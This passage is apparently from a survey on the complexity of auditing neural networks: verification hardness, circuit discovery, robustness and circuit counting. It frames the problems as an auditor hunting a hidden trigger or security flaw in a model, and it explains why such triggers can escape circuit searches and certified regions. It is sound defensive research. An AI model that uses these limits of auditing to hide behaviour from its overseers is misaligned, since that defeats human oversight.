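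The starting point is a version of Clique in which every vertex has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The vertices are labelled with whole numbers that form a Sidon set, meaning that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. In a small example, the red vertices are 1 and 2, the green vertex is 4, and the blue vertices are 8 and 13. The edges are 1–4, 1–8, 4–8, 2–4 and 2–13.

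The network has one input for each colour, and the input's value selects a vertex. A group of three hidden neurons computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)+1)-\mathrm{relu}(16(x-w))+\mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)-1),$$

which is 1 when $x$ equals the label $w$ and falls to 0 once $x$ is an eighth away from it. Similar groups respond when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the labels at the two ends of an edge. Because the labels form a Sidon set, each sum identifies one edge.

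The inputs (1, 4, 8) score three points for the vertices and three for the edges, whose sums are 5, 9 and 12. The inputs (2, 4, 13) score only five, because $4 + 13 = 17$ is not the sum of any edge. In general, the highest possible total is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the graph has a clique with every colour, and at least one point lower otherwise. The network in the example subtracts five from the total, so its output is above 0 on some input exactly when such a clique exists. It has 30 hidden neurons in one layer.

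Extra layers make the problem harder still. Each of the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contains the one before it, and theorists believe that each is strictly larger. The table gives Froese and colleagues' results with the input dimension as the parameter. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, and a network is injective if no two inputs give the same output.

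| Question about a ReLU network | One hidden layer | $h$ hidden layers, $h \ge 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input give an output above 0? | W[1]-hard | W[$h$]-hard |
| Can the output take every value? | W[1]-hard | W[$h$]-hard |
| What is the largest output, to within any constant factor? | W[1]-hard | W[$h$]-hard |
| What is the Lipschitz constant? | W[1]-hard | W[$h$]-hard |
| Is the network injective? | FPT | coW[$h-1$]-hard |

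The prefix "co" means that yes and no answers are exchanged, as in coNP. A low input dimension usually does not make these problems tractable, and the clearest exception is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer is injective. An earlier algorithm does this in time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial in the number of neurons, where $d$ is the input dimension. The first factor is 7,776 for five inputs and about 26 billion for ten, whatever the size of the network. Another exception is computing the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network, whose weights are restricted so that the output is a convex function of the input. This takes polynomial time for one way of measuring distance and is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension for another. Neither result lets an auditor determine whether any input gives an unsafe output, which is the main question in an audit.

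If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network's output ever exceeds 0 is NP-hard even with a single input. Depth is also a poor parameter for this single-input problem, because the problem parameterized by depth is W[$t$]-hard for every $t$.

The best known general method extends the division into regions to deeper networks, one layer at a time. It takes about $n^{hd}$ steps for a network with $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons each. Froese and colleagues proved that this is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. If it is false, a method with a smaller exponent may exist. The W-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so a fixed-parameter tractable method would still imply FPT = W[1].

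### Narrow networks and repeated runs

Networks with very narrow layers can still be hard to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), proves that deciding whether any permitted input gives an unsafe output is NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer. The networks in the proof have to be deep, because a network that is both narrow and shallow has few neurons in total. Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and the paper lists width 2 as open. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that verifying even extremely narrow ReLU networks is as hard as verifying programs.

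Limiting width helps even less when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as a controller does when its decisions affect its next input. Bournez and colleagues show that a width-4 network run this way can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

The network has to store the whole tape in a few numbers. It encodes the tape as a base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is $55/64$. A full tape that begins with 0 gives a number between $1/3$ and $1/2$, and one that begins with 1 gives a number between $5/6$ and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a few ReLU neurons read the first symbol without error. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the tape along by one place.

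Two of the network's four values store the tape on either side of the reading position, along with the machine's internal state, and a third is working space. The fourth is needed because a verifier considers every point in a continuous range, and most points do not represent a tape because their base-4 digits include 0 or 2. If the network reads such a digit, the fourth value rises above 0 and stays above 0. An output counts as unsafe only if the fourth value is 0, so these points cannot produce an unsafe output.

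The difficulty of verification then depends on the limit on the number of runs.

| Limit on the number of runs | Can the width-4 network reach an unsafe state? |
|---|---|
| $T$, where the question's length is at least $T$ | NP-complete |
| $T$, written in ordinary digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The second row is harder than the first because a few digits can specify a very large number of runs. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs that take at most exponential time to check. Unlike most results in this area, the last two rows do not depend on an unproved conjecture. No polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXP-complete problem, and no algorithm is always right on an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

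Language models also feed their output back in as they write, but the theorem does not cover them directly. Bournez and colleagues leave open the case of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. They do extend the NP-completeness of a single pass to width-6 networks with smooth activation functions, including the GELU and Swish functions common in language models, with a tolerance for small violations. Because their construction multiplies by 4 at every step, they also believe, but have not proved, that repeated runs would be easier to verify if the network could never magnify small differences.

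### Neurons that can switch

The number of unstable neurons is a more helpful parameter for verification. A ReLU neuron is stable over a set of inputs if it is active on all of them or inactive on all of them, and unstable otherwise. The hidden neuron in the 40-input toy network is unstable over the full range of requests, because its weighted sum ranges from −39 to 1. If the auditor considers only requests that lack one particular detail, the sum never exceeds 0, so the neuron is stable and always outputs 0.

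Only unstable neurons add to the number of activation patterns a verifier has to check. With $U$ of them, it has to solve at most $2^U$ linear programs, so verifying a single pass is fixed-parameter tractable in $U$. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that verifiers that work through these patterns have to check all $2^U$ in the worst case, and that each neuron they can prove stable halves that number. Thirty unstable neurons give about a billion patterns, and proving ten of those neurons stable leaves about a million.

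$U$ depends on the set of inputs as well as on the network. Few neurons may be unstable when an audit checks small variations on one request, but almost all may be unstable when it checks every permitted request. Complete verifiers are therefore better suited to checking small variations. Bournez and colleagues list the effect of $U$ as an open problem for networks that run repeatedly.

### Circuit robustness

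The main positive result for circuits concerns a question about a limited set of suspects. Suppose the auditor of the code-writing model has a set $H$ of neurons that might produce the security flaw, and wants to know whether deleting some of them would stop it on a request $x$. A network $M$ is $k$-robust on $x$ relative to $H$ if

$$(M\setminus H')(x) = M(x)\quad\text{for every } H'\subseteq H \text{ with } |H'|\le k.$$

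A yes answer means that no deletion of up to $k$ suspects changes the output, so the flaw on $x$ survives every such deletion. If the answer is no, the combination whose deletion changed the output is a certificate that the auditor can confirm with one run.

In general this problem is coNP-complete. If $H$ contains all the hidden neurons, the problem is as hard as the ablation query, because it is the same query with yes and no exchanged: the network is $k$-robust exactly when no set of at most $k$ neurons changes the output. Keeping $k$ small or the network shallow does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate the largest $k$ for which the network is $k$-robust to within a fixed margin.

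A small $H$, on the other hand, does make the audit feasible. The algorithm deletes each combination of up to $k$ suspects in turn, which takes at most $2^{|H|}$ runs of the network on $x$. The times below assume a thousand runs a second.

| Suspects | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

Checking 1,000 requests takes 1,000 times as long as checking one, or a little over an hour for 12 suspects. Yavuz exhaustively tested groups of 12 neurons in language models using the same enumeration, but patched the neurons instead of deleting them. For larger sets, limiting $k$ makes some checks possible. Forty suspects have 10,700 combinations of three or fewer, which take 11 seconds to check for one request.

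An auditor who only tries deleting all the suspects at once may wrongly conclude that they do not matter. Suppose the suspects in the small network that computes $A + B - C$ are A and C. Deleting A alone stops the flaw, but deleting both leaves B with nothing subtracted from it, so the flaw remains. Deleting all the suspects at once is a safe shortcut if the network has no negative weights after the input layer, because deletions can then only lower the output.

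The answer also depends heavily on which neurons are in $H$. In the network built from the sets {p, q, r}, {r, s}, {p, t} and {s, t}, no deletion among p, q and r changes the output, because the neuron for {s, t} stays active, but deleting r and t does change it. An auditor who left t out of $H$ would get a correct answer to the robustness query but could still miss how to disable the behaviour. The algorithm does not help auditors choose which neurons to include in $H$, and they have only heuristics for doing so.

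### Robustness on every input

The global version requires the output to stay the same on every possible input. The 2025 paper by Adolfi and colleagues is inconsistent about this version. Its discussion extends the fixed-parameter result for $|H|$ to global robustness, but its summary table marks that case as open, and its proof covers only the case where the number of inputs is also a parameter. The algorithm in the proof tries every combination of suspects on every possible setting of the yes-or-no inputs. For one suspect in the 40-input toy network, it would need about 2.2 trillion runs.

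The proof is the version to rely on. In the open case, the answer is no unless P = NP. For any logical formula, we can build a network in which one hidden neuron outputs 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the network's output copies that neuron. Let $H$ contain only that neuron. Deleting it makes the output 0 everywhere, so the network is robust exactly when no input satisfies the formula. If an algorithm's running time grew faster than polynomially only in $|H|$, it would run in polynomial time when $|H| = 1$, and so would solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

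Global robustness is still easier than most global queries about circuits. Adolfi and colleagues place it in Π2 and prove that it is coNP-hard, but the upper bound can be lowered to coNP. One combination of suspects, together with one input on which deleting that combination changes the output, is a short proof that robustness fails. The query covers every combination and every input, so its quantifiers do not alternate as they do in the search for a global circuit. An auditor can give the whole question to a SAT solver as a single formula, but the solver is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

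### Values in a real model

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, is an example of how large these parameters are in practice. It has 32 blocks, each with an MLP that takes 4,096 numbers as input and has 14,336 hidden neurons, for a total of 458,752 hidden neurons. The leading open-weight models are now much larger. Llama's neurons use a smooth gated function instead of ReLU, and its blocks also contain attention, so the ReLU results in the table are a guide to scale but aren't proven for this model.

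At a thousand runs a second, testing the deletion of each pair of the model's MLP neurons on one request would take about three years, and testing each group of three would take about 500,000 years. If just one of the model's MLPs used ReLU, the bound on the number of linear regions would exceed $10^{3{,}700}$. Of the parameters that allow a fixed-parameter tractable audit, the auditor directly controls only the size of the suspect set.

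| Parameter | Effect on the audit | Value in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Circuit search is W[1]-hard even with four layers | 32 blocks |
| Size of weights | Circuit search is W[1]-hard even if every weight is 0 or 1 | 16 bits per weight |
| Size of the requested circuit | W[1]-hard; exhaustive search takes about $n^k$ runs | Auditor's choice; about $7\times10^{94}$ sets of 20 neurons |
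| Total number of neurons | FPT, but only by trying all $2^n$ subsets | 458,752 in the MLPs |
| Number of inputs | Verification at fixed depth is polynomial for each fixed number, but W[1]-hard or worse | 4,096 for each MLP |
| Width | Verification is NP-complete at width 4 if depth can grow | 14,336 |
| Number of unstable neurons | Verification of a single pass is FPT, with $2^U$ linear programs | Depends on the inputs under examination |
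| Number of suspects | Local robustness is FPT, with $2^{\lvert H\rvert}$ runs; global robustness is coNP-hard even for one suspect | Auditor's choice; about a million runs for 20 |

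## Weaker questions that can be answered, and circuits with proofs

Besides keeping the list of suspects short, an auditor can make an audit feasible by asking a weaker question. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit becomes easy if the auditor sets no limit on its size and needs to identify only one neuron whose removal would make the circuit insufficient. Hadad and colleagues instead accept long running times to find circuits with proofs, but only for small networks and small changes to the input.

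### Quasi-minimal circuits

For a network $M$ and an input $x$, a quasi-minimal circuit is a circuit $C$ with a known neuron $v$ such that

$$C(x) = M(x) \quad\text{and}\quad (C\setminus\{v\})(x) \neq M(x).$$

The neuron $v$ is a breaking point of $C$. Every neuron in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, but in a quasi-minimal circuit the auditor knows of only one, and any number of the others may be superfluous.

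To find such a circuit, the auditor lists the hidden neurons in any order and considers removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The output is right with nothing removed and wrong with everything removed, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. The auditor can find such a point by binary search, testing the network with half the list removed, continuing in the second half if the output is still right and in the first half if it is wrong, and repeating. Each test halves the range, so $n$ hidden neurons need at most about $\log_2 n$ tests. The search works even if the output switches between right and wrong many times along the list, because it only requires the two ends to differ.

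On the 13-neuron clique network, the list might start with the vertex neurons A to E and continue with the edge neurons AB, BC, AC, CD, DE and EA, and three tests are enough.

| Neurons removed | Edge neurons still active | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | None | 0 | Remove fewer |
| A, B | CD, DE | 0 | Remove fewer |
| A | BC, CD, DE | 1 | Stop |

The search returns the whole network except A as the circuit, with B as the breaking point. This circuit has 12 neurons, while the smallest sufficient circuit has eight. Three of the 12 are edge neurons that do nothing without A. If the list instead begins with D, E, CD, DE, EA and A, the search finds the eight-neuron circuit, also in three tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest ordering the neurons by a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to steer the search toward smaller circuits.

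The method only runs the network, so it doesn't depend on ReLU. For the 458,752 hidden MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, it needs at most 19 tests, which take about 0.02 seconds at 1,000 runs per second. Anyone can check the answer with two runs, one with $v$ and one without.

Removing $v$ breaks the circuit, but it may not break the full network. In the example, B is the breaking point once A is gone, yet removing B from the full network leaves four active edge neurons and an output of 1. The breaking point is therefore worth investigating, but it does not by itself answer the ablation query.

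The search also requires the emptied network to give the wrong output. In the toy network with 40 inputs, this happens only on the all-ones request, so the search has no solution on any other request. The query can therefore explain an unusual output but not one that the network gives by default.

Adolfi and colleagues leave the global version open. The binary search carries over, but each test must verify that a circuit matches the network on every input, which is coNP-complete.

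### Quasi-minimal patching and concept neurons

The same search works with patching. As in the earlier patching query, $y$ is a safe request and $X$ is a list of requests that set off the flaw. The flaw appears if the auditor patches nothing, and the model gives the safe output $M(y)$ on all of $X$ if the auditor patches every hidden neuron with its value on $y$. A binary search between these extremes finds a set of neurons that, when patched, gives $M(y)$ on every request in $X$. It also finds one neuron in the set such that the output changes on at least one of those requests if the auditor stops patching it. With 100 requests, 19 tests take 1,900 runs.

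The result lets the auditor control the model on the listed requests, but it may reveal little about the flaw. An MLP's hidden neurons affect its output only through the last hidden layer, so a list that starts with that layer always yields a set of neurons within it. The auditor can use that set to overwrite the model's answer, but it doesn't show where the flaw arises.

A third easy query is to find neurons that respond to one concept. Adolfi and colleagues call them gnostic neurons, and neuroscientists have also called them grandmother neurons. The auditor supplies requests $X$ that contain the concept, requests $Y$ that do not, a threshold $t$ and a number $k$. The task is to find at least $k$ neurons whose values are $t$ or more on every request in $X$ and below $t$ on every request in $Y$. This takes polynomial time because the auditor can run the model on both lists and check each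 neuron separately, without searching through combinations.

Neurons that pass are good candidates for the suspect set in the circuit robustness query. The auditor can silence each one in turn to check whether it affects the output, which passing does not show. The query remains easy if this effect is also required. The test misses a concept that several neurons represent jointly if none of them passes alone. It also needs examples of the concept, so it cannot find a trigger that nobody has thought of.

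### Four degrees of minimality

Between a circuit with one known breaking point and the smallest circuit of all, there is room for other standards. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a network with two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2\oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal components cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit works if the XOR of the components it keeps is also $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

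| Circuit | Strongest standard it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, but removing $v_6$ does not |
| $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ | Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it |
| $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ | Locally minimal | Removing any one breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $\{v_2,v_4\}$ | Minimal | It computes $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, and no smaller circuit inside it works |
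| $\{v_1\}$ | Minimum | No working circuit has fewer components |

Hadad and colleagues call the last two standards "subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal". They also mistakenly present $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their own definition it is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five makes the output wrong on some inputs. Without $v_2$, for example, nothing cancels $v_3$. The full network is the example that separates the two weakest standards.

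A search that removes components one at a time can get stuck when some components cancel in pairs. Starting from the full network, it can delete only $v_6$, so it stops with five components whatever order it uses, although $v_1$ alone would suffice. This gap can grow without limit as cancelling pairs are added. Hadad and colleagues construct ReLU networks in which 1,000 pairs would leave the search with 2,001 hidden components when one is enough.

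Binary search has a weaker guarantee but can do better here because it removes several components at once. With the order $v_6, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5, v_1$, its first test deletes $v_6$ and the pair $v_2, v_3$ together, and it finishes with $\{v_1,v_4,v_5\}$.

### Monotonic tests

Stronger guarantees usually require more tests. In the table, a test is any check of whether a circuit works. A test is monotonic if every circuit that passes it still passes after components are added.

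| Search | Tests for $n$ components | For $n = 1{,}000$ | Guarantee for any test | Guarantee if the test is monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | 10 | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass, removing components singly | $n$ | 1,000 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Minimal |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 500,500 | Locally minimal | Minimal |
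| Hitting sets, from groups of up to three | About $n^3/6$ | 167 million | None | A lower bound on the minimum size, and sometimes the minimum circuit |

One pass is enough if the test is monotonic. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller working circuit, and let $c$ be a component of the final circuit that is not in the smaller one. When the search tested removing $c$, the remaining circuit still contained the smaller working circuit, so by monotonicity it passed. The search would therefore have deleted $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in the final circuit.

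Monotonicity also explains why the hitting-set method works. By definition, every working circuit contains a member of each blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that contains a member of each blocking set works. If it failed, then by monotonicity the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the circuit would contain none of them. The minimum circuit is therefore the smallest set that hits every blocking set. The smallest blocking set is a smallest necessary circuit.

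Without monotonicity, the method can give a wrong answer. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network breaks the output. The algorithm would record five blocking sets of one component each and return all five components as the smallest circuit, although the smallest circuit actually has one component.

A test that sets the excluded components to zero is not monotonic, as the network that computes $A + B - C$ showed. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must match the network for every input in one region, even when the excluded components take any values they could have on inputs from a second region that contains the first. Those values include the one an excluded component would have on the original input, so a circuit that passes with the component excluded also passes with it included.

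The proof also requires that, if the excluded components take values from different inputs, some single input in the second region produces the same mixture. Even two identical neurons whose value varies violate this demanding condition, because no input gives them different values. The experiments took all replacement values from one input at a time, which does not guarantee the condition. Their proofs that a circuit agrees with the network still hold, but their claims about minimality hold only if the test was monotonic.

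### Certifying a circuit over a region

An ordinary search tests each deletion on a few sample inputs. To cover a continuous region, Hadad and colleagues replace this test with a proof. In the experiments on image classifiers, the search starts from three images $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of the same class and requires

$$|C(z) - M(z)| \le \delta \quad\text{whenever every pixel of } z \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of some } x_j.$$

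Here $C(z)$ and $M(z)$ are the scores that the circuit and the full network give to the correct class, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

A verifier normally analyses one network, so the method combines the circuit and the full network into one. It stacks a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both from the same input layer and outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two sets of scores differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that none does, the search deletes the component and moves on to the next.

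The verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds the possible outputs with linear functions and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Each query had a 45-second limit. If a query times out, the answer is unknown, and the search has to keep the component to preserve the guarantee.

A variant handles replacement values by running the full network on a second input, which ranges over a region, and giving the circuit's excluded components their values from that run. A three-branch version checks both kinds of variation at once, which is the stricter test described above.

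### What certification costs

The experiments used four networks, with at least 100 groups of three images each. One network classifies handwritten digits, one classifies small colour photographs, one recognises German traffic signs, and one, TaxiNet, helps to steer a taxiing aircraft and outputs a single number instead of class scores. The ordinary search tested each deletion only on the three images. The table shows how often its circuits met the requirement over the whole region, which the certified circuits always did.

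| Network | Components | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

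The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on every network. Certification took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long but added only about one to three components on average. So most ordinary circuits were wrong on some input very close to the images used to find them, and a few more components would have fixed them.

Certified circuits stay close in size to ordinary ones only while the region is small. On the digit network, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 left none of the ordinary circuits valid and increased the average size of a certified circuit to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, certified circuits averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little.

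The results also depend on which requirement is chosen. Keeping the correct class's score within $\delta$ does not ensure that the circuit and the network choose the same class, since another class's score can change. Hadad and colleagues tried two other requirements on the digit network. When the winning class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of ordinary circuits met the requirement throughout the region, and they averaged only 5.2 neurons. When every class's score had to stay within 4, only 6% met it.

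A separate experiment on 50 digits compared the search methods under the stricter test. Binary search finished first but returned larger circuits. Removing components one at a time in a single pass took longer and found smaller circuits. The hitting-set method needed thousands of verifier calls for each image. For one image it returned an empty circuit, because the test passed with every component excluded. Hadad and colleagues left that case out.

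For an auditor looking for a rare trigger, the larger limitation is that certification covers only a region near inputs the auditor already has, so a certified circuit can omit the mechanism they are looking for. In the 40-input toy network, the hidden neuron is inactive throughout a small region around any ordinary request. A circuit certified for that region would leave the neuron out, and the certificate would still be correct. Scale is also an obstacle. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

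*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee that takes less computation and concerns the dataset rather than the input region. It uses randomized smoothing, which repeats circuit discovery on many random subsets of the dataset and abstains on any component where the results are not clear enough. The certificate proves that the circuit would stay the same under up to a certain number of edits to the dataset. In the experiments, these circuits were also smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data. But a method can consistently return the same wrong circuit, so this certificate does not replace a proof that the circuit matches the network.

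### Why greedy searches find something useful

Most circuit discovery in language models uses no proofs. The greedy method that could miss the smallest circuit in the clique network was a version of Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats the model as a graph of components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with connections that carry information between them. Working back from the output toward the input, it replaces the values each connection carries with values from another input, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold.

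ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for two language tasks, which is more than its inventors claim in their conclusion.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain why greedy search can succeed even though finding small circuits is NP-hard. Greedy search suits the quasi-minimal problem because the first deletion it rejects identifies a breaking point. The circuit at that stage still reproduces the behaviour and contains a component it needs to do so, which is often enough to be informative. The same account predicts the problems usually seen with these circuits, which can contain many superfluous components, fail on inputs outside the dataset, and vary a good deal in quality with the task and the settings.

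Not all of this follows from complexity theory. The hardness proof for minimal circuits applies when the auditor also limits the circuit's size. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm can always find some minimal circuit, however large. The XOR network shows only that removing components one at a time does not always find one. A circuit that fails outside its dataset may fail because the data were too narrow, as in the box task.

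The evidence from published circuits is consistent with the account but does not test it directly. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six circuits from the literature preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to them, and whether they were minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a model came close to meeting all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

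### Faster methods with weaker guarantees

ACDC needs a separate experiment for each connection, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these experiments at once. A refined version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each example. Researchers then rank the connections by their average score and keep the smallest top-ranked group that reaches a target faithfulness, typically 80%. This is a quasi-minimal search that adds connections in order of score. The last connection added is a breaking point, since the group without it misses the target, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that any of the others are.

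Averaging the scores can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues found a circuit from an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions, and compared it with the circuits for each task alone. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The merged circuit was about as faithful on each task as the single-task circuits, so testing faithfulness would not have shown that it combined two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the examples by their attribution scores, then finding one circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

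CircuitLasso, the regression method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, goes further and makes no interventions. It records the model's activity in one forward pass per example and fits a sparse linear model that predicts later components from earlier ones. On 16 synthetic models with known circuits and one real language task, it matched the accuracy of attribution patching in a fraction of the time, and it has run on models with up to nine billion parameters. However, it optimizes the fit between components and never checks whether the resulting circuit reproduces the model's output. Its developers acknowledge that methods that search directly for a faithful circuit offer guarantees that theirs does not.

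An auditor can recover part of what is lost by using the fast method's results to order the neurons for a binary search. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the search would take at most 19 more tests. It would produce a circuit that reproduces the flaw on the chosen request, including one neuron that the tests show the circuit needs.

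## Counting the circuits that produce a behaviour

An auditor who has found one circuit for the security flaw may want to know how many others there are. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a heuristic search is more likely to find a suitable circuit if there are many. The auditor would also learn from the count how many explanations compete with the one already found. Counting the circuits exactly is harder than finding one, and even estimating their number reliably is NP-hard.

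The 13-neuron clique network is small enough that its circuits can be counted by hand. Of its 2,048 possible circuits, 126 are sufficient on the input 1, so a random guess succeeds about once in 16 tries. Only 20 of the 126 are minimal. Twelve of these have nine neurons, seven have ten, and one has eight, which is the minimum circuit for the triangle ABC. A counting query therefore has to specify whether to count sufficient, minimal or minimum circuits.

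### Reductions that preserve the number of solutions

Counting the sufficient circuits of at most $u$ neurons on an input $x$ is in #P, the class of counting problems for NP, because one run checks each candidate. One way to show that the problem is also #P-hard is a parsimonious reduction, which preserves the number of solutions. An ordinary reduction is not enough because it guarantees only that a solution exists in one problem exactly when one exists in the other. It could convert a graph with one clique into a network with a thousand suitable circuits, so counting the circuits would not give the number of cliques.

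The reduction from Clique is parsimonious, because each clique of size $k$ corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit within the bound $u$. For example, a graph with three triangles gives a network with three sufficient circuits of at most eight neurons. No smaller circuit is sufficient, so the count is the same whether the auditor includes circuits of exactly $u$ neurons, circuits of at most $u$, or only the minimal ones among them. The count is also the same for global circuits, because each of these circuits matches the network on both possible inputs.

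Counting cliques is #P-hard because it is equivalent to counting vertex covers, which theorists already knew to be #P-complete. A set of vertices is a clique exactly when every unconnected pair includes at least one vertex outside the set. The vertices outside a clique therefore form a vertex cover of the graph whose edges are the unconnected pairs, and each such cover corresponds to one clique. In the example, the unconnected pairs are AD, BD, BE and CE. Each includes D or E, so A, B and C form a clique.

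| Circuits to count | On one input | On every input | With depth, weight size and circuit size as parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, with a set or limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Minimal, with a set or limited size | #P-hard | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Minimal, of any size | #P-hard | #P-hard | No result |

The class #W[1] is the counting version of W[1]. The twelve parameters that fail to make finding a small circuit fixed-parameter tractable also fail to make counting such circuits fixed-parameter tractable, unless FPT = W[1].

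Adolfi and colleagues list the local counts of minimal circuits as #P-complete, but their proof assumes a fast way to check that a circuit is minimal and does not supply one. Removing neurons one at a time is not enough to check this, as the XOR network showed. They also describe the global counts as #P-complete, but they prove only #P-hardness. Placing those counts in #P would require a fast way to check that a circuit matches the network on every input, and this problem is coNP-complete.

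### Minimal circuits of any size

For the last row of the table, Adolfi and colleagues start from the problem of counting minimal vertex covers, which Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979. The clique network does not establish the result in that row because it also contains larger minimal circuits that do not correspond to cliques.

Their network needs the same extra assumption as their approximation proof, but the simpler vertex cover network again does not need it. Its sufficient circuits correspond to vertex covers, so its minimal sufficient circuits match the graph's minimal covers one to one. The graph with vertices A to E has four minimal covers, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, C, E} and {B, C, E}, so the network has four minimal sufficient circuits.

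An auditor can find one of these circuits quickly, but counting them all is #P-hard. Because the network has no negative weights, the auditor can delete vertex neurons one at a time to find one, restoring any whose removal changes the output.

### Toda's theorem

A count of solutions answers two kinds of question immediately. If it is above zero, some candidate works, and if it equals the number of candidates, every candidate works. It is much less obvious that counting also helps with questions that alternate between "some" and "every". Toda proved in 1991 that it does. As *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) summarizes the theorem, a polynomial number of calls to a #P oracle is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. (An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of one kind instantly.)

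Suppose an auditor had a tool that instantly counted the sufficient circuits of at most $u$ neurons on a single input. By Toda's theorem, the auditor could use it to find small global circuits and detect hidden triggers in polynomial time, even though each query concerns only one input. An instant verifier would not be enough for trigger detection unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The theorem also limits what an auditor can do with a SAT solver. If polynomially many calls to a solver could always produce an exact count, every problem in the hierarchy would reduce to polynomially many NP questions, and the hierarchy would collapse. The same argument applies to a solver for Σ2 or any other fixed level, except that the collapse would be at a higher level.

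Exact counting remains practical if the auditor has a short list of suspected components. Deleting each subset of them in turn, as in the circuit robustness test, also gives the exact number of subsets whose deletion stops the flaw on one request, but the count covers only the listed components.

### Estimating the count with a solver

An auditor rarely needs to know whether a model has 126 suitable circuits or 127. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, define a good estimate by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an allowed probability of failure $\delta$:

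$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon}\le \text{estimate}\le (1+\varepsilon)N\right]\ge 1-\delta,$$

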